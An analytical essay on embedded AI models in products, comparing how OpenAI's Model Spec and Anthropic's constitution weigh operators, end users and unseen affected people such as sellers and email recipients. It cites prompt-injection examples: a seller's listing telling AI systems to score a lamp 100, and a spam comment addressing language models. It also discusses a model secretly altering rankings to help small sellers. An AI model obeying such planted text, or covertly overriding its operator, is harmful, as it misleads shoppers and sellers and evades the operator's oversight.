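# Whose interests an AI model inside a product should serve when the people it affects cannot see it

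## Models inside products and the people they act on

An embedded model is an AI model that works inside a product, where software uses its output directly or shows it to people without marking it as a model's work. Embedded models rank search results, sort incoming messages and finish half-typed sentences. They follow instructions from the company that built the product, and the people they affect often do not know that a model is there. Unlike chatbot users, these people mostly cannot see what they are dealing with, argue with it or close the window. That makes it harder to settle whose interests the model should serve when the company wants one thing and they would want another.

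Three ordinary products serve as running examples. On an online marketplace, a shopper types "desk lamp" and a model scores several hundred lamps so the site can list the highest-scoring ones first. At a help desk, a customer fills in a form about a fault and a model picks the team that will deal with it. In an email program, a model suggests the rest of a sentence in grey text as someone types, and the writer can press a key to accept it.

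The *operator* is the company or person that builds the product and instructs the model (OpenAI's documents say "developer"). An *end user* is a person who uses the product, whether or not they know it contains a model. The shopper, the customer with the form and the person writing the email are all end users, and so are the help desk staff who work through the sorted queue. An *affected person* is anyone whose situation the model's output changes. This usually includes end users, and it also includes the seller whose lamp ends up on page nine and whoever receives the email.

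The seller is a slightly awkward case because sellers use the marketplace to list their goods. But the ranking happens in the search, which affects sellers even though they aren't the ones using it. The product here is therefore the search, and the seller is outside it.

A *principal* is a party whose instructions the model should follow, rather than one whose interests it should only consider. Anthropic names three principals in the constitution for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its technology, and end users. Sellers and email recipients are not on the list. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on assistants built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI model that reads and writes text), uses the word more narrowly, for a user whose goals, instructions, authority or resources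 the assistant should represent. This definition suits an assistant that works for one person but fits an embedded model badly, because the operator gives the instructions and the end user, if there is one, may not know the model is there.

The operator gives those orders mainly through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that is written before anyone uses the product and that end users normally cannot see. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of system prompts in commercial products, describes them as the primary way companies turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. In a chat, the user's requests also influence what the model does, but a model that sorts support tickets may never get any instructions beyond the system prompt.

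### What people do not know

People can be uninformed about an embedded model in several ways, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

Some people affected by a model inside a product do not know it is there. A shopper may think the marketplace sorts by price or sales. A customer may think a clerk reads the form, and that mistake can hurt the customer because people write differently for a clerk. They start with the background, apologise for the trouble and mention the actual fault only in the last line. Someone who knew that a machine would choose one of a handful of labels would probably start with the fault.

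Others know that a model is there but not what the operator has told it. This is usual for people who use AI products, and there is some evidence on what the hidden instructions contain. Lin and colleagues examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and classed each as protecting users or working against them. Nearly every product (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction. About 40% had at least one that worked against users, often in the same prompt as a protective one. One such instruction told the model to use what it knew about a person and to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation".

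Operators have respectable reasons for keeping prompts private, as the same audit acknowledges, because a published prompt is easier to attack and copy. The 40% figure should not be generalised too far, since the sample consists of chatbots, coding assistants, autonomous agents, search and research tools and some specialised applications, mostly products that people recognise as AI. Prompts inside marketplaces and help desks could be better or worse. They are certainly less likely to leak, since a customer who sees only a web form cannot get the model to repeat its instructions.

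The model also affects people who never use the product, such as the recipient of an email containing a suggested sentence or a seller whose goods the model ranks in search results. An on-screen notice that a model wrote the suggestion or ranked the results would inform the writer and the shopper, but the recipient and the seller would not see it.

Chen and colleagues give the fullest recent account of people in this position, though it is incomplete. They reviewed 58 studies, published between 2023 and 2026, of assistants that were designed for one user but ended up involving other people. They define a *non-user* as someone who does not operate the assistant but is involved with it in some other way. The assistant may hold information about that person, as when a user's mailbox contains messages from friends and colleagues. It may pick up the voice or image of someone nearby. Or the person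 may be exposed to its output or actions.

The review also sorts involvement into direct and indirect, and it surprisingly counts the email recipient as directly involved. Across the 58 studies, the reviewers identified 118 separate risks and made 123 assignments of people to roles, 100 of them direct and 23 indirect. But 41 of the direct assignments are for recipients and interlocutors, meaning people who communicate with the assistant's user through messages or actions that the assistant mediates. Counting those 41 as indirect would make the split 59 direct to 64 indirect.

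A person who haggles with somebody else's negotiating agent is addressing the agent, so it is fair to call that involvement direct. The label is odd for someone who opened an email and read a sentence that a model had proposed. It also fits poorly with the review's own definition of a non-user, which includes people exposed to an assistant's output. The finding that four-fifths of the involvement is direct therefore depends heavily on how one classifies recipients.

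The review does not cover the other two products. It excluded studies that used a model only as an analytical tool, for instance to classify or predict, and a ticket-sorting model only classifies. Its counts therefore don't measure how many people ranking and routing affect, or how badly.

### One support request from start to finish

Sorting support messages is a common exercise for programmers learning to build with language models. In a tutorial from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, programmers use a model to assign each message a category. One sample message reads, "I'm having trouble logging into my account. Can you please assist?"

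Suppose a real customer sends that exact sentence through a software company's support form. The form's software saves the text, gives it a ticket number and assembles a request to the model. The request contains the customer's sentence and a system prompt that somebody at the company wrote months ago. The prompt explains that customer messages will follow, lists the permitted categories (say billing, technical support, account management and general enquiries) and requires one of them in a fixed format. The request may also contain the customer's four earlier tickets about the same fault, if the programmer thought to include them.

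The model returns a single label, "account management". A few lines of code, rather than a person, check the label against the list of permitted categories and move the ticket into the account team's queue. Nylas, which sells tools for connecting software to email, describes a similar process in a guide to sorting an inbox. In it, the model returns a priority from 1 to 5 and a yes or no on whether the message needs an answer. A check confirms that the values have the right form, and other software can then route the message using those fields alone. Because the check covers only form, it would not catch a 2 that should have been a 5.

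The customer, meanwhile, gets an automatic note saying that the company has received the message, then waits ten minutes or two days, depending on the queue. The customer can observe only the wait, which looks the same whether the model chose well or badly.

The customer might instead be unable to log in because a stranger has taken over the account and is spending money through it. The sentence on the form would be the same, so the ticket would get the same label and be grouped with those about forgotten passwords. That label is reasonable, because nothing in the text points to theft.

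In a chat, the model would naturally ask what happens when the customer tries to log in. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model in the help desk's position should not ask. The document distinguishes interactive use, where a person converses with the model in real time, from programmatic use, where software consumes the output. It encourages clarifying and follow-up questions only in interactive use. In programmatic use, the model should produce exactly what was requested, in the specified format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. This is because a program that expects one of four labels cannot use a question and may well crash if it receives one.

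A model inside a product may also have no way to add an explanation. One of OpenAI's examples is a short piece of code that should find the smallest number in a list, but starts its search from zero and so wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. A developer asks the model to add type annotations (notes that state what kind of data each variable holds) and to output only the modified code. OpenAI says the model should add the annotations, leave the bug and not mention it. If a person asks for the same annotations in a chat, the model should add them and then point out the bug. The model may be able to spot the bug in both cases, but in the first its output has no place for a warning. A ticket-sorting model has the same limit with every ticket, even when it could have written "this may be a break-in, worth a quick check".

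The help desk's customer never sees the label the model gives their ticket and so cannot dispute it, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer in a chat can say so in the next message and the model can try again. The support worker who opens a mislabeled ticket can pass it to the right team, and presumably often does, but by then the customer has already waited in one queue. The correction also stays in the ticketing software unless the operator has built a way to feed it back to the model.

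Much of this seems to depend on what the operator includes or leaves out, knowingly or not, rather than being inherent in embedding a model. In another OpenAI example, a developer builds a coding helper that may respond only through function calls, and supplies one function for answers and another for clarifying questions. When a request is vague, the model should use the second function. A help desk could similarly add a fifth category, "unclear", that sends the customer a question or passes the ticket to a person, though this would take some staff time.

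### What the model has to go on

OpenAI's models reach most products through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get output back. OpenAI writes that in these applications the model has "no way of knowing" whether the product has any end user apart from the developer. If there is one, the model also cannot tell how the messages it receives and produces relate to what that user does or sees.

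In Vercel's tutorial, the message from a customer who cannot log in comes from a file of samples, and no real person is waiting for help. A model cannot tell this from the message alone, because the same words could come from a live help desk. OpenAI has a rule for this sort of doubt when an action has side effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The model should act as if the effects will be real unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary, even when it is probably in a test. The rule was not written for ticket labels, but the same reasoning applies, since a model loses very little by treating an imaginary customer as real.

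The format of a model's input helps show who is speaking, but less than it seems to. OpenAI trains its models on conversations, which are lists of messages, each with a role that marks its source. System messages come from OpenAI, which can add ones that the operator does not see. Developer messages come from the operator, and what most people call the system prompt is a developer message in OpenAI's scheme. Assistant messages come from the model, and tool messages come from programs that the model has called. User messages come from end users, but OpenAI also describes the role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

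The application sets each message's role, and the model cannot independently check it. A user message may therefore hold a customer's complaint, a row from a product database, half an email or a summary that another model wrote. Developers may also send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model produced. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that chat formats typically provide one "user" role for all human input. An email thread among five people with different interests then arrives under that single role.

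Where the operator puts the customer's words can even change whether they count as instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, plain text in a user message can contain instructions, though they carry less authority than the operator's. Quoted text has no authority by default and is treated as information. Suppose a customer writes "please put me through to the fraud team". As plain text, this is a request to the model, but inside quotation marks it is only data about a person who wants the fraud team. A sensible model might choose the same label either way, but whether the customer has asked it for anything depends on quotation marks that a programmer may have added for security or just for tidiness.

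OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, in May 2024, described a setting called "interactive", which a developer could switch off to get bare output without chatty additions. The October 2025 version lists only one setting, a cap on the length of messages, and the model has to work out from the request whether the use is interactive or programmatic. It treats use as interactive by default, unless someone with enough authority tells it otherwise. A request counts as programmatic if it comes with a schema (a machine-readable template for the output) or an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting". OpenAI has revised the document since, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the roles or the definitions.

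The old setting would not have helped the locked-out customer anyway, because it covered only the format of the output, not the people the output would affect. A developer could switch it off for a private script or for a help desk with a million customers, and the model could not have told which.

The model depends on the content of the task for that. OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere in the product. This is a real limit, but the model can still observe quite a lot.

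OpenAI expects models to make inferences about people nobody has mentioned. In one of its examples, the entire input is a question about whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI counts a flat "no" as a violation because the model has failed to consider that a parent may be listening with a child. The only hint of this is that children tend to care about the question. The better answer hedges so that a child can go on believing.

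By that standard the three products are easy cases. A list of lamps with shop names attached implies sellers, and a request to rank them implies that some will do worse than others. A draft that begins "Dear Dr Osei, I'm sorry to have to tell you" implies a recipient who is about to get bad news. A message that says "my account" and "please assist" implies someone who is stuck, and a list of team names implies that the answer will decide where the message goes. OpenAI's sentence about having no way of knowing concerns end users, and it is hard to tell whether there is one. But the task often shows whether anyone stands to be affected, as the sellers' names do in the lamp list, even when there is no sign of whether a shopper is looking at the results.

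The content seldom shows how large the effect is. A seller listed on page two might lose the month's rent, or nothing if most of the shop's trade comes from elsewhere. A support worker might check every label within the hour, or never. The locked-out customer might also be able to phone. The inference can also be wrong, since those support messages could be last year's tickets, which an analyst is counting for a report.

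The problem gets worse when the operator divides the work among several models. Suppose the help desk receives messages in a dozen languages and uses one model to translate them, a second to summarise them and a third to choose the label. The customer wrote that this was the third attempt to get an answer, that money was disappearing and that the account belonged to an elderly parent. The summary reads "customer cannot log in". Each model has followed its instructions, but the third, whose label decides how long the customer waits, has the least information. It may not be able to tell that it is reading a summary, because the text arrives in an ordinary user message.

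The task of ranking can be divided even further. An operator may send the lamps to the model one at a time, ask it to score each from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the search, and leave the sorting to ordinary code. The model then never compares two sellers. It returns 71 for one lamp and, in a separate request, 74 for another, and neither request includes the fact that those three points separated the first page from the second. That information exists only in the operator's software, where only the operator can see it.

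## How published model specifications rank operators, users and others

A model specification is a document in which an AI developer states how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, and both cover what a model should do when an operator and an end user want different things. Neither document gives a seller or an email recipient any say over the model. Those people depend on rules about what the model must not do to anyone, and on general advice to take them into account.

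OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and that phrase covers more people than "users" does.

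The order of authority is older than these values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The version of 27 October 2025 is therefore still a good guide to how the scheme works, and the rules and examples below come from it unless a later date is given.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and calls the resulting order the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the one at the higher level wins. From top to bottom, the levels are:

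1. Root: fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation, including OpenAI itself.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users (by age, for example) but that operators and end users cannot change.
3. Developer: the operator's instructions, plus a few defaults that the operator can explicitly override.
4. User: the end user's instructions, plus defaults that the operator or the end user can explicitly override.
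5. Guideline: weak defaults that give way even to hints. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.
6. No authority: quoted text, files, images, the output of tools, and the model's own earlier messages.

An operator can switch off a fourth-level, or "user-level", rule without asking the end user, because operators rank above end users. The name is easy to misread as meaning that only the end user can give up the rule.

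To find out which instructions apply, the model first collects all those in the Model Spec and in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the authority level of its source. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest. If two root-level rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

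In the marketplace example, the operator's system prompt tells the model to score lamps by how well they match the search, and the software passes in each seller's listing as quoted text. One seller has added a line telling AI systems to give the lamp 100 points. Quoted text has no authority, so the model should treat the line as a fact about the listing and score the lamp as usual. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model sorts blog comments into spam and not spam. The model should classify one comment as spam because it promotes a cryptocurrency, even though the comment tells any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam.

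This is a good rule for ranking, since otherwise the pushiest seller would come first. It also means that a seller with a fair complaint, such as that the site has wrongly marked the shop as a reseller, cannot get the model to act on it by writing it in the listing. The complaint counts only if the operator's instructions make it relevant.

The interests of people without authority can help a model work out what an operator meant by an instruction, but they can't change what the operator meant. Under a root-level rule, the model should interpret instructions in light of the plausible goals and preferences of "developers, users, third parties, and OpenAI". If the help desk's system prompt says to put urgent tickets first, the model can consider what is urgent for the customers and move up a calm message from someone who is losing money. If the prompt says to sort by the size of the customer's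 contract, the instruction is already clear, and the model has no such room for interpretation.

### The rules that bear on affected people

Whether these people have firmer protection depends on particular rules and the level OpenAI has given each one.

| Rule | Level | Can the operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between people | Root | No |
| Privacy | Root | No, but most sorting and summarising of supplied data is exempt |
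| No targeted political manipulation | Root | No |
| No goals of the model's own, including law enforcement | Root | No |
| No misleading the user about hidden instructions | Root | In effect yes, by marking the instructions confidential |
| Limiting side effects, including on non-users | Root in October 2025, user since October 2026 | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Honesty, including towards third parties | User | Yes, by explicit instruction |
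| Objectivity | User | Yes, by explicit instruction |

The fairness rule carries over best to an embedded model. Under it, the model must not discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits, unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, someone asks the model to score a student's proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5. If the proof gets a 5 when the student is called Mike, giving the same proof any other score when the student is called Maria violates the rule. Likewise, a lamp's score shouldn't depend on whether the seller's name sounds foreign.

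The protection is much weaker outside protected traits. In two other examples, a user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn. The model should refuse to write "no white people" in the ad, but should write "no parents" without objecting. Parents looking for a room are affected people too, and the ad excludes them just as completely. Brand, shop size and length of time on the site are not protected traits either. The fairness rule also requires the model to ignore irrelevant details, but in a shop's own search the operator largely decides what is relevant.

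Under OpenAI's rules, the model must not give out private information about people, even if it is available somewhere online, but there is a large exception for material the user supplies. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that rearranging material adds little danger when the user already has it. The exempt tasks include summarising and classifying, which make up most of what a help desk's model does.

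That reasoning works less well at the scale of a product. A company with a million customer messages cannot read them all, so it learns something new when a model sorts them by signs of debt or illness. OpenAI forbids the model to infer missing parts of disallowed content, but it is hard to say whether the label "probably in debt" adds information about a customer or only classifies what the customer wrote.

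The rule on political manipulation protects people outside the conversation more directly. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse, and no operator can change that. The same rule would apply to an email program's suggestions if they helped someone write such a letter. It is less clear whether the rule applies to ranking, because it covers "advice, instructions, or content", and a model that orders existing news stories to suit each reader's fears produces none of these in the ordinary sense. In the Model Spec's opening pages, OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation. This promise covers every deployment, but it is company policy and doesn't give the model a procedure for telling when a ranking amounts to exclusion.

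Affected people lost some protection from side effects in 2026. Under the 2025 rule, the model should prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". The rule was at root level, so an operator could not remove it. The October 2026 version moves it to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

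The difference may be larger for operators, since an explicit line in a system prompt can now override the rule. It probably matters little to the three running examples, since a label or a score does not obviously count as a side effect, and the email program's model only proposes words for the writer to send.

### Honesty that an operator can switch off

By default the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", whether by stating falsehoods or by withholding something that would materially change what they believe. On its face this rule covers the email recipient, but it is a user-level default, so a developer can override it. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep the underlying model secret. The system prompt tells the model to say it doesn't know, or to deflect, if anyone asks. The approved reply to a user who asks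 outright is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth".

The model should also be objective by default, giving a balanced account of contested questions, but an operator can have it answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The person asking may then get a one-sided answer without knowing why, as OpenAI acknowledges in a note to the example.

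There are decent reasons to let operators override a model's defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A debate-practice app needs a model that argues one side, and a game needs characters who say false things. In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that only an explicit instruction can override these defaults because they are "anchors for trust and predictability". Having to ask for a different factual stance "keeps the shift transparent and legible".

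This argument is convincing when the person who gives the instruction also reads the answer. If I tell a model to argue that the earth is flat, I know it is doing so because I asked. But with embedded models, the operator normally gives the instruction in a hidden system prompt, so only the operator can see the shift, and making it explicit there doesn't inform the person it might mislead.

A root-level rule fills part of the gap. If a hidden instruction materially changes the answer, the model must not apply it quietly in a way that would mislead the user. Suppose an operator has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres with no comment would violate the rule. But an operator can exempt an instruction by adding a sentence that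 explicitly marks it as confidential.

### No goals of its own

Under another root-level rule, the model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the Model Spec. It must not aim to preserve itself, gather computing power, or raise revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. An ordinary retailer is not such a provider, and it can tell the model to work towards higher sales.

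The same rule bars the model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. If the marketplace's model suspected that the operator was ranking small sellers low to force them out of business, it should not write to a regulator. Nor should it add a few points to each small seller's score to compensate, even though this would be easy to do and hard to notice.

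The model can still refuse. A separate root-level rule bars it from helping an operator do something illicit, and under a system-level rule it should work within applicable law. OpenAI thus distinguishes refusing to take part in a wrong from acting to stop it. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI explains that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This approach may help affected people as well as harm them. A model that secretly corrected rankings to help small sellers could also secretly change them to help someone else, and sellers could not find out about either.

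### Rules that assume a conversation

Many of the gentler rules in the Model Spec depend on the model saying something. It should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, express uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, and add a short disclaimer to medical or legal information. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back. When the output is just a team name or the number 71, the model can do none of this, and it is unclear what following such rules would mean.

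A deeper problem with the honesty rules is that they apply only when someone is misled. A score of 71 arguably states that the lamp matches the search fairly well, but the shopper never sees the score. The shopper sees products ranked under a heading such as "best match", which the operator's designers wrote. If the operator has told the model to score partly by profit margin, 71 accurately answers the question the model was given, and the false impression arises later, on a page that the model has no access to. Similarly, the rule about hidden instructions protects "the user", and OpenAI tells the model to treat the user as the recipient if the conversation includes a user message. In the marketplace, that message may contain only a row from the product database.

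Other rules still apply after the move, including fairness, as the example of the two students shows, and the rule that quoted text has no authority. The model can also still refuse, though only in a crude form. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is told to answer only yes or no when asked whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either answer would reveal something about the number, so the model should ignore the format and decline in a sentence. More generally, if the format includes a way to refuse, the model should use it, and otherwise it should break the format.

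When a model's output goes straight to software, breaking the required format can have the side benefit of bringing in a person. If the help-desk model wrote a sentence instead of a label, its output would fail the software's check, and a well-built system would then pass the ticket to a person. A badly built one might retry until it got a label, or drop the ticket.

A model that can only label customer messages as refunds, deliveries, accounts or other might receive, "There's a smell of gas from the heater you sent, so when do I get my refund?" Under root-level rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should try to prevent imminent harm when it identifies a dangerous situation, but must also stay strictly within the agreed scope of its task, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. On one reading these rules conflict, and when root-level rules conflict the model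 should do nothing. That is sensible for a chatbot unsure whether to call the police, but a sorting model that returns nothing may leave the message about gas in no queue at all. A short warning in place of a label is probably better read as a refusal to use an inadequate format, which OpenAI allows, but the Model Spec has no example that settles this.

The lack of hard examples is a more general weakness, and Mowshowitz makes it his main new criticism of the October 2026 version. He argues that several rules would produce the same answers to many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. His earlier post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, described the February 2025 version as essentially three specifications, one setting up the chain of command and the others giving particular rules for safety and for performance. The chain settles conflicts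 between levels cleanly, but it helps much less when both rules sit at the same level, as in the gas example. Examples would have to show how to resolve those conflicts.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The company acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they do.

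### Promises that bind ChatGPT only

OpenAI holds its own consumer products to a higher standard than its customers' products. In ChatGPT and similar services, it commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It also promises that customisation and personalisation will never override any rule above guideline level, except to comply with the law. Honesty and objectivity are user-level rules, which rank above guidelines, so the promise covers them. In March 2026 OpenAI restated part of this, writing that it will never use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

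OpenAI encourages operators who build on the API to do the same but does not require it, because the commitments "may not make sense in all cases". The debate-practice app, for instance, could not exist under them. OpenAI also trusts that operators who restrict their end users too much will lose out to competitors, and it points out that people can always get a transparent experience through OpenAI's own products.

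How much that last point matters depends on who is affected. A shopper who has some reason to distrust the marketplace's ranking can ask ChatGPT to compare desk lamps. The customer who cannot log in has to use the help desk of the company that holds the account, whatever model it runs. The seller cannot move the lamp off page nine by asking ChatGPT, because the lamp's position depends on the search that shoppers use.

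### Usage policies

OpenAI's usage policies may forbid an operator to ask for something that the Model Spec permits a model to do. These policies are rules for customers, and OpenAI enforces them against accounts. The notes in the Model Spec refer to them where the model's own rules let it comply. After the Fred example, OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may violate the policies. After the affirmative action example, it says that some forms of intentional deception violate them and may lead to action against the operator's account. The policies also prohibit spam, scams and political campaigning.

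OpenAI explains the division of labour by saying that such violations are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they concern how someone uses the content after the model has produced it. That explanation holds for ranking products, because whether a list misleads shoppers depends on what the page tells them. OpenAI, unlike the model, could check the page.

But someone has to notice a violation before anyone can act on it. OpenAI says it uses automated monitoring to detect potential violations, and monitoring works best when the text looks suspicious. Requests to score desk lamps look harmless whether or not the operator is honest about the results. Complaints are the other obvious source of information, but people who don't know that a model ranked them are unlikely to complain to the company that made it.

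Other developers' published rules mostly either guide the model's behaviour or bind operators, but not both. Google has guidelines on what its Gemini app should avoid producing, and xAI has posted system prompts for its Grok chatbot. Both concern the company's own product, so they offer little guidance on what an outside operator may tell a model to do. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models, which operators can download and run themselves. As a condition of the licence, the policy forbids operators from discriminating unlawfully in areas such as employment, credit and housing, but it doesn't set out an order of principals for the model to apply.

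### Anthropic's principals and everyone else

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, covers the same topics in a different style. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October 2026 revision widened this difference.

Anthropic's constitution sets out a "principal hierarchy" in which Claude gives the most weight to instructions from Anthropic, then operators, then end users. The order is looser than OpenAI's, and a principal's place in it can depend on conduct. An operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of the trust that operators normally get. Otherwise Claude should treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats a reasonable employer, and follow unusual instructions without an explanation if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for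 them. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against those users' basic interests. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should point them to emergency services when life is at risk and not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. It should not manipulate or deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or help with illegal acts against them, such as discrimination or unauthorised data collection.

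OpenAI lets operators override several of these by explicit instruction. By contrast, Anthropic's rules allow a bot called Fred to decline to reveal which company's model it runs on, but not to deny being Claude. Claiming not to know would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's honesty standard, which also rules out deliberately creating false impressions.

Some of the protections, like OpenAI's conversational rules, only work when the model converses with someone. A model that returns a label cannot tell a customer what it is unable to help with, and nobody will sincerely ask it whether it is an AI. The bar on unlawful discrimination and data collection still applies, since a ranking can discriminate even when the model writes no text.

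Claude should treat instructions from sellers and email recipients as information, much as OpenAI's models treat quoted text. The interests of these people still count. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh the costs and benefits of its actions for people outside the conversation as well as inside it, and its standards for good professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. When Claude negotiates for a buyer, it should be honest and considerate towards the seller while arguing only the buyer's side.

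Anthropic's approach covers affected people more broadly than anything in OpenAI's list, because it doesn't require someone to have foreseen their situation and written a rule for it. But it is also less predictable. A marketplace can read OpenAI's rules and work out fairly precisely what the model should do with an instruction. Under Anthropic's approach, the answer depends on how heavily the model weighs a seller's lost sale against a business's freedom to arrange its own shop, and neither the operator nor the seller can look that up.

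### "Rank our own brand first and do not say so"

Suppose the marketplace sells lamps under a house brand, and its system prompt contains that instruction. Several hundred other sellers offer lamps on the same site.

Under OpenAI's scheme, an operator's hidden instruction to favor its house brand is a developer-level instruction, so the model should follow it unless a higher-level rule forbids it. The fairness rule doesn't forbid it, because a brand is not a protected trait, and the rules on privacy and political manipulation don't apply. The rules on legality would apply if hidden self-preference were illegal where the shop operates, but the model may not know where that is, and it should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Honesty and objectivity are user-level defaults, which the operator has explicitly overridden. The model should put the house brand first even if the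 shopper types "desk lamp, no house brands", because that is a user-level request and the operator's instruction outranks it.

One of OpenAI's examples supports the same conclusion. A store called Acme tells its shopping assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products, and the model should comply. But shoppers know that Acme's assistant is selling Acme's products, while a site that lists hundreds of sellers encourages people to believe that the best match comes first. That difference matters to shoppers, but in OpenAI's scheme it would matter mainly to whoever enforces the usage policies.

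The second half of the instruction, "Do not say so", changes nothing in a bare list, which has no place for a disclosure. It would matter if the site added a chat window and a shopper asked why a certain lamp was at the top. The phrase probably marks the arrangement as confidential, although OpenAI does not say what wording is enough. If so, the model should decline to discuss it. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie of omission, and a lie of omission to an outright lie, but it prefers all three to revealing confidential information. In an extreme case, the model could therefore lie to the shopper to protect the operator's secret.

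Claude would probably produce the same list. Shops promote their own brands all the time, so the instruction has a plausible business reason, and for most sellers, losing a sale to a house brand is an ordinary part of trading on someone else's site. It would be different if the system prompt also told Claude to present the order as an independent quality rating, because Claude would then be helping to deceive shoppers against their interests. In the chat window, Claude could decline to explain the ranking, but it could not claim that the lamps were in order of relevance.

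The operator can also avoid the question entirely by asking the model for an honest score for each lamp and having its own code add thirty points to the house brand afterwards. The shopper and the sellers would see the same page as if the model had favoured the house brand itself, but neither OpenAI's rules for its models nor Anthropic's would apply, because no model was told to favour anyone.

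## The case for serving the operator and the case for serving the affected person

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules would both let the marketplace's model put the house brand first. Whether the rules should allow this depends on why an operator's wishes might outweigh a shopper's or seller's interests, and on whether those reasons still hold when neither the shopper nor the seller knows a model is involved.

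### Reasons to defer to the operator

Courts can hold an operator accountable but not a model. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, give the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. The airline argued that the offer wasn't binding, but in February 2024 a tribunal ruled that it was. If a company must answer for what its product does, it seems fair to let the company decide what the product does. If a model moved small sellers up the list on its own initiative, the marketplace would be responsible for a choice that nobody there had made or known about.

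But the Air Canada customer knew what the chatbot had promised and could take that promise to a tribunal, whereas a seller on page nine has no similar evidence. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as changing a booking. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only one clearly described a way for people to contest an action. Companies may have complaint routes that they don't publish, and these documents concern agents rather than ranking or sorting models. Still, a service of either kind can follow its operator's policy exactly and leave the people it affects without any recourse. Shi and DiFranzo add that accountability requires somebody who can question a decision and order a correction, and that a log is at most evidence for that process. Legal accountability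 is therefore a good reason for a model to defer to its operator only where affected people can realistically use the law.

Operators also have information that the model lacks. A marketplace may rank a seller low because buyers keep returning the seller's lamps, or because its fraud team suspects that the seller's safety certificates are fake. A help desk may put one customer's tickets first because that customer is a hospital whose contract promises an answer within the hour. Without that information, either instruction could look like favouritism, and a model that corrected for it would do harm.

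This is a good reason to trust the operator about facts, but a weaker reason to trust its judgment when it profits from the answer. The marketplace probably knows better than anyone whether its own lamp is good, but it gains the most from recommending the lamp.

OpenAI's argument is mostly about the power of the company that makes the model. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as a goal for the company, not one it wants its models to pursue by themselves. It wants models to follow the chain of command even in cases where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on values on which people differ.

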